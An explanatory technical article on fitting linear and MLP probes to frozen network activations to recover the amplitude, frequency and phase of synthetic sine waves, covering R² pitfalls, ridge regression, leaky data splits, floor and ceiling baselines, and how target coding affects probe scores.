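# Linear and MLP probes for generative parameters in latent representations

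## What does it mean to probe a network for generative parameters?

Researchers use probing to find out what information a trained neural network's internal activity carries. They record that activity for many inputs, then fit a small separate predictor, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from the recordings. If the probe predicts the property well for inputs not used to fit it, the recordings carry information about that property. The property can be anything with a known value, such as the grammatical class of a word or the loudness of a sound clip.

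When the inputs are synthetic, the property can be one of the numbers used to generate them, called a generative parameter. For example, a program that makes artificial waves first picks a frequency and then computes the wave, so the true frequency of every wave is known. Probing for generative parameters is a regression problem, usually scored by R², the share of a parameter's variance that the probe's predictions account for on held-out data. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean. Many researchers fit two probes to the same recorded activations, a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum, and an MLP probe, which is itself a small neural network. The difference between their scores is evidence about how the network encodes the information.

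### A sine wave through a frozen network

A sine wave with three parameters is enough to show every step:

y(t) = A sin(2πft + φ)

The amplitude A sets the height of the wave, the frequency f sets the number of cycles per second, and the phase φ sets the wave's position in its cycle at t = 0. For each wave, we draw the three parameters independently and uniformly, with A between 0.5 and 2, f between 0.5 and 5 hertz, and φ between 0 and 2π. One draw might give A = 1.2, f = 3 and φ = 0.8. We then evaluate the formula at 250 evenly spaced times from −1 to 1 second, and repeat the process for 2,000 draws to make a dataset.

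*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same experiment, with the same time window and frequency range but a fixed amplitude. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on many synthetic datasets to predict a new dataset's missing points from its known ones in a single pass. A linear probe recovered the frequency of the waves from the internal activations of one such public network, TabPFN 2.5, with an R² of 0.993.

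A network transforms its input in a sequence of layers, and each layer outputs a vector of numbers for every position in the input. These vectors are the network's latent representation of the input, or latents for short. In TabPFN 2.5, each vector has 192 entries. If a network of that width treats a wave's 250 samples as 250 positions, each layer outputs 48,000 numbers per wave, which is a lot for a probe trained on only 2,000 waves. The common remedy is mean pooling, which averages the vectors over positions to give one vector h of 192 numbers per wave.

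A probe can score low because averaging the latents over positions destroyed information they contained. Suppose one entry of the latents copied the value of the wave at each position. For f = 3, the window holds six whole cycles, so the positive and negative halves cancel and the pooled entry is essentially zero for any A and φ. If the entry held the square of the wave instead, its average would be A²/2, or 0.72 for A = 1.2, which preserves the amplitude. Sharma and colleagues measured this effect in one of the networks they trained themselves. On mean-pooled latents, the R² of an MLP probe fell from 0.999 for signals with one unknown parameter to 0.560 with four and 0.333 with six. A learned weighted average over positions raised the last two figures to 0.610 and 0.404, so plain averaging accounts for some of the loss, but probably not most of it.

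Some networks don't need pooling. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts how a robot's actions will change a scene. It also represents each video frame by 192 numbers, but takes them from one dedicated summary position and passes them through a small additional layer.

The network stays frozen while the probe is trained, so fitting changes only the probe's weights. Otherwise, the network would learn to encode the generative parameters the probe is trained to predict, and the probe's score would reflect that training instead of what the network had already learned. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system.

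### Linear and MLP probes

A linear probe predicts a parameter p as a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant:

p̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₉₂h₁₉₂ + b

The linear probe has 193 adjustable numbers: 192 weights and one constant. Each parameter gets its own probe, so the three probes for amplitude, frequency and phase have 579 in total. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty stops the probe from balancing huge positive weights against huge negative ones when several latents carry nearly the same signal.

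An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

p̂ = v · σ(Wh + c) + b

With 64 hidden units, W holds 64 different sets of 192 weights, and c adds a constant to each of the 64 sums. The probe then applies a nonlinear function σ to each sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A final weighted sum, with weights v and a constant, gives the prediction. The MLP probe therefore has 192 × 64 + 64 + 64 + 1 = 12,417 adjustable numbers, about 64 times as many as the linear probe. Because σ is nonlinear, the MLP probe can approximate squares, products and square roots of latents, which no weighted sum can.

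The 64-unit probe comes from Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*. They looked for reverberation, loudness and pitch in the 512-entry latents of an audio network, where the linear probe has 513 adjustable numbers and the MLP probe has roughly 32,900. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas on models that generate traffic scenes. MLP probes vary a good deal in size. Sharma and colleagues fitted one on 1,300 waves with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which gives it about 91,000 adjustable numbers on 192 latents. A probe that large can do a fair amount of computing of its own, which makes its score harder to interpret.

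### Present, linearly decodable, used

When a probe predicts frequency with a high R², people may say that the network "encodes" the frequency. They use that word for at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in h, meaning that some function of the latents, however complicated, predicts the parameter. A probe that succeeds on held-out data establishes this, but a failed probe does not refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Absence is easiest to establish from how the network is built. If a network rescales every wave to the same height before doing anything else, waves with A = 1 and A = 2 produce identical latents, and no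 probe can tell them apart. Martel and colleagues found real audio networks that carry no trace of loudness because their design ignores the overall level of the input.

The presence of the parameters in a representation is also unremarkable, because the raw input already contains them. The 250 samples of a noiseless sine wave determine A, f and φ. By the data processing inequality, no later layer can contain more information about them than the samples do. But a network can change how easily that information can be extracted. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the danger quickly.

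Linear decodability is the stronger claim that a weighted sum of the latents suffices. A sine wave's amplitude, for example, is decodable from the raw samples but not linearly decodable. At any fixed time t, amplitude A and frequency f, A sin(2πft + φ) averages to zero over all phases. Each raw sample therefore has zero covariance with both A and f, and so does every weighted sum of samples. The best linear probe on the raw wave can only output the mean of each parameter, so its R² is 0 for both. The mean of the squared samples, however, is A²/2 or very nearly, so an MLP probe can use the same 250 numbers to estimate the amplitude.

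Processing inside a network can let a linear probe largely recover a parameter that it could not recover from the raw input. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, probed nine networks that forecast time series for the frequency of an oscillation. Linear probes scored near zero on the raw history and between 0.49 and 0.80 on the networks' latents, where 1 matches a reference estimator that knows the form of the wave and its other settings. In seven of the nine networks, the score peaked past the middle layer.

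Weighted sums matter in practice because the last stage of many networks is itself one. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a study of forecasting networks, justifies linear probes this way. The final stage of the forecaster PatchTST is a linear map, so the paper treats what a linear probe can recover as being in the format that stage can use.

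Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the parameter information in h to produce its output. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the network are trained separately. The probe's score would be the same if every later layer ignored the parameter. A layer may carry the phase of a wave simply because nothing has removed it. Yang and colleagues tested nine networks on straight-line trends. In eight of them, a linear probe recovered the slope almost as well as the reference estimator, with scores of 0.998 or higher, but in three of those eight, changing the slope of the input pushed the forecast the wrong way. Showing that a network uses a parameter requires intervening on the latents or the input and checking how the output changes.

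If a linear probe can decode a parameter from the latents, the latents contain information about it. They must also contain that information if the network's output depends on it. But the network can use information that a linear probe cannot decode, because its later layers are nonlinear. Poor linear probe performance is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a parameter.

### Where the method came from

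Researchers first probed latent representations in language processing. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 works, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio proposed putting a linear classifier on every layer of an image network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first of sixteen blocks to 31 per cent after the last, decreasing at almost every block. This steady improvement was surprising because training had directly pushed only the last layer to separate the classes. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the classes that the network was trained to output, but they noted that probes could also predict any other property of the input. Over the next few years, many researchers, most of them in language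 processing, trained probes to do this.

The use of known generative parameters as targets originated separately, in research on disentanglement, which looks for networks whose latents separate the underlying causes of the data, ideally with one latent for each cause. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) complained that people still judged such networks mostly by looking at pictures. They proposed training the network on synthetic data, fitting regressors from its latents to the true factors, and examining the regressors' errors and weights. Their data were 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot, with two viewing angles and three colour values sampled independently for each image.

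They also fitted both a linear and a nonlinear regressor, and the networks' ranking depended on which was used. With the linear regressor, InfoGAN's latents gave the lowest error, 0.23 against 0.37 for a variational autoencoder. With random forests, a nonlinear method built from decision trees, the autoencoder had the lower error, 0.09 against 0.13. The autoencoder's latents apparently held at least as much information about the teapots, but a weighted sum could not extract all of it. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later introduced separate scores for how much information a representation contains about a factor and how little probe capacity is needed to extract it. Current studies of sine waves in frozen networks combine this regression on known factors with the layer-by-layer probing of Alain and Bengio.

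### What known parameters make possible

Synthetic data give the probe exact targets. Labels on natural data contain measurement error, which limits the probe's score for reasons unrelated to the network. Synthetic data also let the researcher control how the parameters vary together. In recorded music, reverberant clips may also tend to be loud, so a probe for reverberation could succeed by detecting loudness. Martel and colleagues guarded against this by altering one attribute at a time and resetting each clip to its original level after adding reverberation. Natural data can also have gaps. Martel and colleagues used a collection of single instrument notes that contained only whole-number pitches, which hurt the regression, so they shifted each note up or down by a random amount of up to six semitones, including fractions of a semitone.

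A known generator has two further advantages over a labelled dataset, and Yang and colleagues rely on both. First, it can produce two inputs that differ in one parameter and share everything else, including the random noise. Second, when the signal is noisy or short, researchers can calculate how well any method could recover the parameter. A raw score of 0.8 is well below the limit if the best possible estimator reaches 1, but close to it if that estimator reaches only 0.82.

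The drawback of synthetic data is that it differs from the data networks process in practice. In the work of Martel and colleagues, a linear probe for reverberation time reached an R² of 0.95 on artificial white noise, 0.76 on finished songs and 0.67 on instrument notes. Real tables and recordings also usually have no true frequency to compare a prediction with, so Sharma and colleagues dropped the frequency target when they moved to real datasets. Adding a synthetic component to a real background partly solves this problem. When Yang and colleagues inserted trends and sine waves of known parameters into windows of real measurements, the median correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values was still 0.94.

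## What does a probe's R² measure, and when is it high?

R² compares a probe's squared error with the error of always guessing the average. For a parameter p, with true values pᵢ and predictions p̂ᵢ on a set of held-out waves,

R² = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the mean of the true values. The fraction is the probe's mean squared error divided by the variance of the parameter, so it is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a probe that always guesses p̄.

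R² is negative when a probe does worse than guessing the mean, and it has no lower limit. Suppose a probe ranks the waves correctly by frequency but predicts each one 2 Hz too high. Its mean squared error is 4, the variance of f in our dataset is 1.69, and R² is 1 − 4/1.69 = −1.37. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) uses the symbol Q² for this quantity, to distinguish it from the r² of a line fitted to the predictions, which cannot be negative.

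### Range and physical units

The denominator depends on how widely the researcher varied the parameter. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has variance w²/12. For f between 0.5 and 5 Hz, that is 4.5²/12 = 1.69, so a probe with a root-mean-square error of 0.3 Hz has an R² of 1 − 0.09/1.69 = 0.95. For waves between 2 and 3 Hz, the variance is only 0.083, and the same probe with the same error has an R² of 1 − 0.09/0.083 = −0.08. The score is negative because guessing 2.5 Hz every time gives a root-mean-square error of 0.29 Hz, slightly lower than the probe's. R² scores from two studies are comparable only if the parameter had about the same distribution in both.

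Multiplying the parameter's standard deviation by √(1 − R²) turns a score back into a typical error. The R² of 0.993 that Sharma and colleagues found for frequency in TabPFN 2.5 corresponds to an error of 0.11 Hz. In another experiment they gave the network 120 samples of each wave instead of 250, and the linear probe scored 0.889, or 0.43 Hz. Both scores look high, but the second error is four times the first. (Sharma and colleagues themselves compare scores only within one setting.)

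Errors in physical units can also mislead. On the 2–3 Hz waves, an error of 0.3 Hz is worse than always predicting the mean frequency, though it sounds small. Errors in physical units also can't be used to compare how well a probe recovers different parameters. An error of 0.3 gives an R² of 0.95 for frequency in hertz but only 0.52 for our amplitudes, which range from 0.5 to 2.

### Correlation

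Some studies report the correlation between predictions and true values instead. Correlation ignores constant offsets and errors of scale, so the probe that reads 2 Hz too high has a perfect correlation of 1. The squared correlation equals the R² that the predictions would have after the best straight-line correction, so R² can never exceed it. The difference can be large. In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026), which predicts gene activity in single cell types from mixed tissue, one set of predictions had a median squared correlation of 0.232 and a median R² of −0.012. Reaching the first figure would require fitting the correction to the test answers, which nobody would have in practice.

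Correlation and R² often diverge when the test data differ from the training data. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probed small networks for bracket nesting depth. On sequences outside the range used in training, the correlation fell but stayed positive, while R² was negative. The predictions were still in roughly the right order, but their values were inaccurate.

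When a probe is tested on a new kind of data, R² is a fairer measure than correlation of whether the probe works, but it can be too harsh a measure of whether the latents still carry the parameter along the same direction. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes for the positions of objects in one drawing style and tested them in another. The mean correlation was 0.65, but R² fell to −58.8 because the latents had a different scale in the new style. Rescaling the probe's output using half of the new images gave much more informative R² values of 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

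### Overfitting and ridge regression

R² on the training data is close to meaningless for a probe with many weights. Suppose we fit a probe on 192 latents to 400 waves by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error with no penalty, and the latents are unrelated to the target. Subtracting the mean leaves 399 dimensions in which the 400 target values can vary. The probe can match the target exactly in 192 of them, so its expected R² on the training data is 192/399 = 0.48. On new waves, the same probe has an R² of about −0.94 if the latents are Gaussian noise, because weights fitted to chance patterns add random error to its predictions. With 1,300 training waves, these values become 0.15 and −0.17. With the 48,000 unpooled latents per wave, least squares would fit any target perfectly on the training data.

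Ridge regression limits this by minimising

Σ(pᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The constant b usually carries no penalty, as in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which uses ridge regression as a baseline for predicting the results of AI experiments. A very large λ therefore pushes every prediction towards the training mean, and R² towards 0.

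The penalty applies equally to all weights, so the latents need a common scale. If one latent varies a hundred times less than another, it needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the prediction, which makes its penalty ten thousand times larger. *Harmonic structure and parametric prediction of instantaneous power in oscillating foils* (2026) deals with this by weighting each penalty term by the largest value of its feature. Most probing studies instead standardise each latent by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

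Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares weights most along directions in which the latents vary least. If n training waves have variance v along a direction, ridge regression multiplies the weight in that direction by nv/(nv + λ). Sharma and colleagues set λ to 1 and trained on 1,300 waves, so a direction with variance 1 loses less than 0.1 per cent of its weight, while a direction with variance 0.001 loses 43 per cent. This shrinkage usually removes noise, but it can also hide a parameter that the network encodes with low variance.

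We choose λ by cross-validation. We divide the training waves into, say, five parts, fit on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Then we take the λ with the lowest average error, refit on all the training waves and score the test set once. We don't choose λ by training error, because λ = 0 always minimizes it, or by test score, because picking the best of many test scores overstates the probe's performance. The method of choosing λ can change R² a great deal. For an image network with random weights, Kutluozen and colleagues found an R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a cross-validated one.

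The means and standard deviations used for standardising should also come from the training set, as should every decision about an MLP probe, such as when to stop training. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for MLP probes of molecular properties. They standardised with training statistics, selected models by R² on a validation set, and reported R² on a third set used in neither step.

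### Splits that leak

Held-out data guard against overfitting only if they are independent of the training data. Each wave in our dataset has its own independent draw of A, f and φ, so a random split is safe. Suppose instead that we draw 40 long waves and cut 50 windows from each, again giving 2,000 examples. If each window has 250 samples and starts 25 samples after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 90 per cent of their samples. Even windows that don't overlap have the same frequency and amplitude if they come from the same wave.

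When the windows come from only 40 waves, a random split puts windows from every wave in both the training and the test set. If the latents contain a pattern that identifies each wave but has no systematic relation to its frequency, a linear probe with 192 weights can map each of the 40 patterns to the right frequency. Its test R² will then be close to 1, but it would fail on a new wave. Splitting by wave, so that all windows from one wave land in the same set, prevents this. Video frames from one robot trajectory and clips from one song should be kept together for the same reason. Cross-validation within the training set needs the same grouping, or the selected penalty will be too small.

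Grouping also matters for error bars, because 2,000 windows from 40 waves contain only 40 independent frequencies. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalysed data on New York City locations, where several entries can belong to one building complex. The original data kept each complex on one side of the split, and Garg also resampled whole complexes to compute confidence intervals.

A stricter test holds out a range of the parameter, for example training on 0.5–4 Hz and testing on 4–5 Hz. A random split only tests whether the probe can interpolate between frequencies it has seen, while holding out a range tests whether the rule it learned still works beyond them. Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole regions in this way when they probed language models for the coordinates of places. But frequency has a much smaller variance in the held-out range, so a low R² there does not by itself show that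 extrapolation failed. A probe that extrapolated to 4–5 Hz with its usual error of 0.3 Hz would score −0.08. Comparing the error in hertz on a random split with the error on the held-out range shows whether the probe got worse.

### Ceilings from noise and short signals

For noiseless waves, the best possible R² is 1. Noise lowers that limit by different amounts for different parameters. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 250 samples. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest squared error that an unbiased estimator can achieve. For amplitude it is 2/250 = 0.008, against a variance of 0.1875, so the limit on R² is about 0.96. For frequency it averages about 0.0006, which leaves the limit above 0.99. An R² of 0.95 is therefore close to the limit for amplitude, but for frequency it means a squared error more than ten times the smallest possible.

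Shortening a recording makes frequency estimates lose the most accuracy. At a fixed sampling rate, halving the recording doubles the smallest achievable squared error for amplitude but multiplies it by eight for frequency, as long as the recording still covers a few cycles. Signals with nearby frequencies move out of phase gradually, so a short recording captures little of the difference between them.

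Fewer samples do not always lower the highest achievable R². In the experiment where the linear probe scored 0.889, 120 samples of a noiseless wave were still enough to determine its frequency exactly, so the shortfall from 1 came from the network, the pooling or the probe.

Neuroscientists use the term "noise ceiling" slightly differently. They predict neural responses, which vary when the same stimulus is repeated, and no model can predict that variation. In probing for generative parameters, the target is exact, and the limit comes from how much information the input contains about it.

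### Floors and headroom

A score can also be high because the parameter is easy to compute from a simple feature of the input, as frequency is in the noiseless waves. A sine wave changes sign twice per cycle, so a two-second window contains about 4f sign changes. Dividing the count by 4 estimates f with a mean squared error of 1/96, which gives an R² of 0.994. The linear probe on TabPFN 2.5 does no better, with an R² of 0.993. Its score is evidence that the network has made frequency linearly decodable, since no weighted sum of the raw samples recovers any of it, but the network may be computing nothing more refined than a count of sign changes.

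Garg turned this kind of comparison into a general method. The researcher first declares some restricted information O, such as the count of sign changes, and the full input I. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O alone:

floor = 1 − E[Var(p | O)] / Var(p)

Here Var(p | O) is the variance that remains in the parameter once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. Garg calls the difference the headroom, and rescales each probe score to the share of the headroom that it recovers:

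U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is negative when a probe scores below the floor. When the distributions are unknown, Garg estimates both reference points by fitting ridge regression, an MLP and two sets of boosted decision trees to O and to I. Garg trains these models on one part of the data, selects the best on another, and scores it on a third. The estimates were close to the exact values in two simulated problems where those values could be computed.

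One of those problems shows how a raw score can mislead. Garg trained transformers to combine 32 simulated studies, each with a reported effect and a known sampling variance. To weight the studies properly, a network must infer how much the true effects vary between studies, which is not given in the input. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both this variation and the sampling variances, while O was the sampling variances alone.

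When Garg switched to much noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the studies contained less information about the hidden variation. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the switch and 0.82 after. The network's latents therefore held about the same share of the available information, even though the largest network's prediction error rose twelvefold.

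Headroom can also vanish when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity and the simple features already predict it, which raises the floor. Garg found high floors of this kind in real data with scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. In one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but sequencing depth alone predicted the target with an R² of 0.60, so the probe recovered 57 per cent of the headroom. In another, the probe's R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, so it recovered a similar share of the headroom, 52 per cent.

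### Published scores, rescaled

Garg then applied the method to four well-known probing studies of language models and a game-playing network. For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, O was the spelling of each name, in the form of counts of every run of two to four characters. The ceiling was unknown, so Garg set it to 1. These are the results for the larger of two Llama-2 models:

| Target | Floor from spelling | Published R² | Share of headroom |
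|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of the R², but on the world and US maps the probes score well above the spelling floor. They do not for New York City, where the smaller model's score of 0.22 is even below the floor. Borough names and numbers in the strings may explain both results. The floor for entertainment may be low because the data split holds out entire creators, so spelling patterns learned from one creator's titles don't help with another's.

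The other three studies measured accuracy, and their results were just as mixed. In the board game Othello, moves flip discs from one colour to the other. A predictor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, gave the correct state of a square 80 per cent of the time. A linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 74 per cent. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" or empty, a linear probe reached 99 per cent, compared with a baseline of 81 per cent.

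For the task of separating true statements from false ones, a baseline that used only wording scored near chance on most datasets but 97 to 99 per cent on two sets of number comparisons. Probes trained on those two sets still scored 97 per cent on Spanish–English translations, where the wording baseline scored 49, so wording is unlikely to explain that result. Probes for the age, gender, education and economic status of a chatbot's user did not clearly beat a simple word count. The conversations came from models told to play users of each type, so the text contained many clues.

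The rescaled values for published studies are rough. A ceiling of 1 is probably too high, which makes U too low. A better predictor from the same spelling or wording could raise the floor, which would lower U. U also becomes unstable when there is little headroom. For the user attributes, it ranged from −1.17 to 0.27, although the raw accuracies were only a few points from the floors. In such cases, Garg compares the raw scores.

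Garg's floor comes from the best of several predictors, most of them nonlinear, while many published probes are linear. A linear probe could therefore fall below the floor simply because it can't fit nonlinear relationships. Garg checked this for Othello by computing the floor with a linear predictor. That floor was 76 per cent, and the black-and-white probe still scored slightly below it.

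## How should phase, amplitude and frequency be written as targets?

The Othello probe that failed on black and white and the one that succeeded on "mine" and "theirs" used the same latents with different labels. The target coding, which is the form in which a researcher gives a parameter to a probe, can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. It can also create or remove a gap between a linear and an MLP probe without any change to the network. The sine wave shows how large the effect can be, because we can calculate the best possible linear R² exactly for simple latents.

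### Phase goes round in a circle

Suppose a network encodes phase φ in two latents, one equal to cos φ and the other to sin φ. As φ runs from 0 to 2π, the latents trace a circle and return to where they started. We then train a linear probe to predict φ itself, as a number between 0 and 2π.

The variance of φ is (2π)²/12 = π²/3. Its covariance is 0 with cos φ and −1 with sin φ, and sin φ has variance 1/2, so the best weight on sin φ is −2. The best linear prediction is

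φ̂ = π − 2 sin φ

This prediction has variance 2, which gives

R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The typical error is 1.14 radians, or 65 degrees, and the worst errors are at the ends of the range. For φ = 0.1 the probe predicts 2.94, and for φ = 6.2 it predicts 3.31. The two waves and their latents are almost identical, but their targets differ by 6.1. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same problem, in which two angles only 2ε apart on the circle can get the values ε and 2π − ε.

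An MLP probe does much better but is still imperfect. Its output is a continuous function of the latents, so it must fall from 2π to 0 along a steep ramp rather than jump. If the ramp is straight and covers an arc of width δ, and the probe is exact everywhere else, its R² is 1 − δ/2π. A ramp 10 degrees wide gives 0.97. The probe gap is then 0.36, even though the network encodes phase as a circle, the simplest form for a periodic variable.

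Rotation estimation has the same problem. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) argues that codings with such a jump can be harder for networks to fit. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) proposes working around the jump with two continuous functions whose ramps lie in different places, so that at every angle at least one is right.

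The score for a raw angle also depends on factors that have little to do with how well the network encodes phase. Around the circle, φ rises steadily and then jumps from 2π back to 0, so it is a sawtooth with Fourier series π − 2(sin φ + ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ + …). If the latents contain sin 2φ and sin 3φ as well as cos φ and sin φ, the linear R² rises from 0.61 to 0.83, even though cos φ and sin φ already determine the phase completely. If we draw phases from only half the circle, there is no jump, and cos φ and sin φ alone give 0.99.

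We therefore give the probe two targets, cos φ and sin φ. We need both to recover φ, because φ and −φ have the same cosine. *SoK* (2021), a review of methods for estimating vehicle orientation, makes this point about using either coordinate alone. On our latents, a linear probe recovers both targets with an R² of 1. We then convert the two predictions back into an angle with φ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ), where ŝ and ĉ are the predicted sine and cosine. atan2 uses the signs of both numbers as well as their ratio, so it places the angle in the correct quadrant.

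The error should also be measured the short way round the circle. If the true phase is 0.05 and the prediction is 6.25, the circular error is 0.08 radians, not 6.20. Random guessing gives an average circular error of 90 degrees. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) follow this whole procedure for the angle of a pendulum in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*.

Reporting both the circular error and the R² for cosine and sine is useful because one can get worse without the other. If a strong ridge penalty halves otherwise perfect predictions of cosine and sine, R² falls to 0.75, but the recovered angles are still exact.

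Phase also needs a reference time. In our formula, φ is the phase at t = 0, the middle of the window, but the phase at the end, φ + 2πf, may be more useful to a forecasting network. If the latents contain the cosine and sine of the end phase, a linear probe for cos φ has an R² of only 0.005, because the difference between the two phases varies by four and a half turns over our frequency range. An MLP probe could do far better if the latents also contained the frequency, because it could learn to compute φ from the end phase and the frequency. Fitting probes for the phase at several times in the window guards against mistaking a linear encoding of the end phase for a nonlinear encoding of phase.

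### Amplitude as a distance

A network might also combine amplitude and phase in one pair of latents, h = (A cos φ, A sin φ). This is a natural choice because the two latents are the coefficients of the sine and cosine terms in A sin(2πft + φ) = A cos φ · sin(2πft) + A sin φ · cos(2πft). In the plane of these latents, each wave is a point at angle φ and distance A from the origin.

The linear R² for A is 0. With A and φ independent and φ uniform, the covariance of A with A cos φ is

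E[A² cos φ] − E[A] E[A cos φ] = 0

and the same holds for A sin φ. Geometrically, waves of equal amplitude form a ring around the origin. All the rings have the same centre, so no straight direction separates large amplitudes from small ones. An MLP probe can approximate √(h₁² + h₂²) and recover A almost perfectly, which makes the probe gap close to 1.

For cos φ, the same latents give a linear R² of

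R² = E[A]² / E[A²]

The linear R² for cos φ and sin φ is 0.89 for our amplitudes, which are uniform between 0.5 and 2, and 0.92 for amplitudes uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. It is below 1 only because amplitude varies. The predicted point (ĉ, ŝ) always lies in exactly the right direction, so atan2 recovers the phase without error. With A cos φ and A sin φ as the targets instead, the linear R² is 1.

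At t = 0, the wave's value is A sin φ at any frequency, so a weighted sum of the raw samples can recover A sin φ almost perfectly. Such a sum can also recover sin φ with an R² of about 0.89, although no weighted sum recovers A or f at all. A linear R² of 0.89 for sin φ from a network's latents would therefore not show that the network had made phase linearly decodable, because it would be no improvement on the input.

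Some mismatches between latents and target lower the linear R² less than this. If a latent contains A² and the target is A, the linear R² is still 0.98. Squaring positive amplitudes stretches the scale but keeps their order, so a straight line fits well.

### Frequency in hertz, octaves or seconds

Frequency has several reasonable scales. Musical pitch follows the logarithm of frequency, and a network could also encode the period, 1/f. All three carry the same information, but a linear probe for f in hertz scores them differently:

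| Quantity in the latents | Linear R² for f, range 0.5–5 Hz | Linear R² for f, range 1–2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| log f | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 1/f | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The loss in R² grows with the ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest, because a wider range covers more of the curve. If f is sampled uniformly, R² for log f falls toward 0.75 as the lower end of the range approaches zero.

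This kind of mismatch shows up as a curve in a plot of predictions against true values. When the latents contain log f, the best linear probe predicts −0.57 Hz for a 0.5 Hz wave, 2.86 Hz for a 2.5 Hz wave and 4.33 Hz for a 5 Hz wave. The predictions are too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Noise in the latents would instead scatter the predictions around a straight line. If we refit the probe with log f as the target, the curve disappears and R² rises to 1.

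Fitting a linear probe to each of the three scales takes little compute, but we should choose the scale using validation data or report all three. The R² values also have different denominators, so it helps to convert every prediction back to hertz before comparing errors.

Frequency can also be written as a set of classes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) does this for Chronos, a network that forecasts time series, and reports the probe's accuracy separately for each frequency. This shows where in the spectrum the probe performs badly, which a single R² would not show.

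A linear classifier with one score per class is also more flexible than a linear regression. It computes a separate weighted sum for each class and picks the largest, so it can divide either f or log f into the right intervals. It can also divide the circle of (cos φ, sin φ) into sectors without a problem where the angle wraps. High classification accuracy therefore doesn't show that a linear regression would work. With class labels, a small error also counts the same as a large one unless the researcher scores the distance separately.

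### Limits that apply to every probe

In the examples so far, the latents contained the parameter, and the coding mainly lowered the linear probe's score. Sometimes the input itself does not determine the parameter. The linear and MLP probes then both score low, and the gap between them can be near zero.

The simplest cause is rescaling the input, which removes absolute amplitude. Sharma and colleagues rescale every signal. With two components, rescaling still preserves the ratio A₁/A₂. If the two amplitudes are drawn independently from the same distribution, that ratio alone allows a linear R² of 0.5 for log A₁. An R² near 0.5 for one amplitude is therefore not evidence that the representation retains its absolute size.

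Sampling can also make waves of different frequencies indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. At four samples a second, a 3 Hz wave with phase φ produces the same samples as a 1 Hz wave with phase π − φ. If f is uniform between 0.5 and 3.5 Hz and phase is uniform, every wave at frequency f has the same samples as an equally likely wave at 4 − f. The best prediction is then always 2 Hz, and no probe can score above 0, although a probe could still recover how far f is from 2 Hz. Our own waves don't have this problem, because 250 samples over two seconds distinguish all frequencies up to about 62 Hz.

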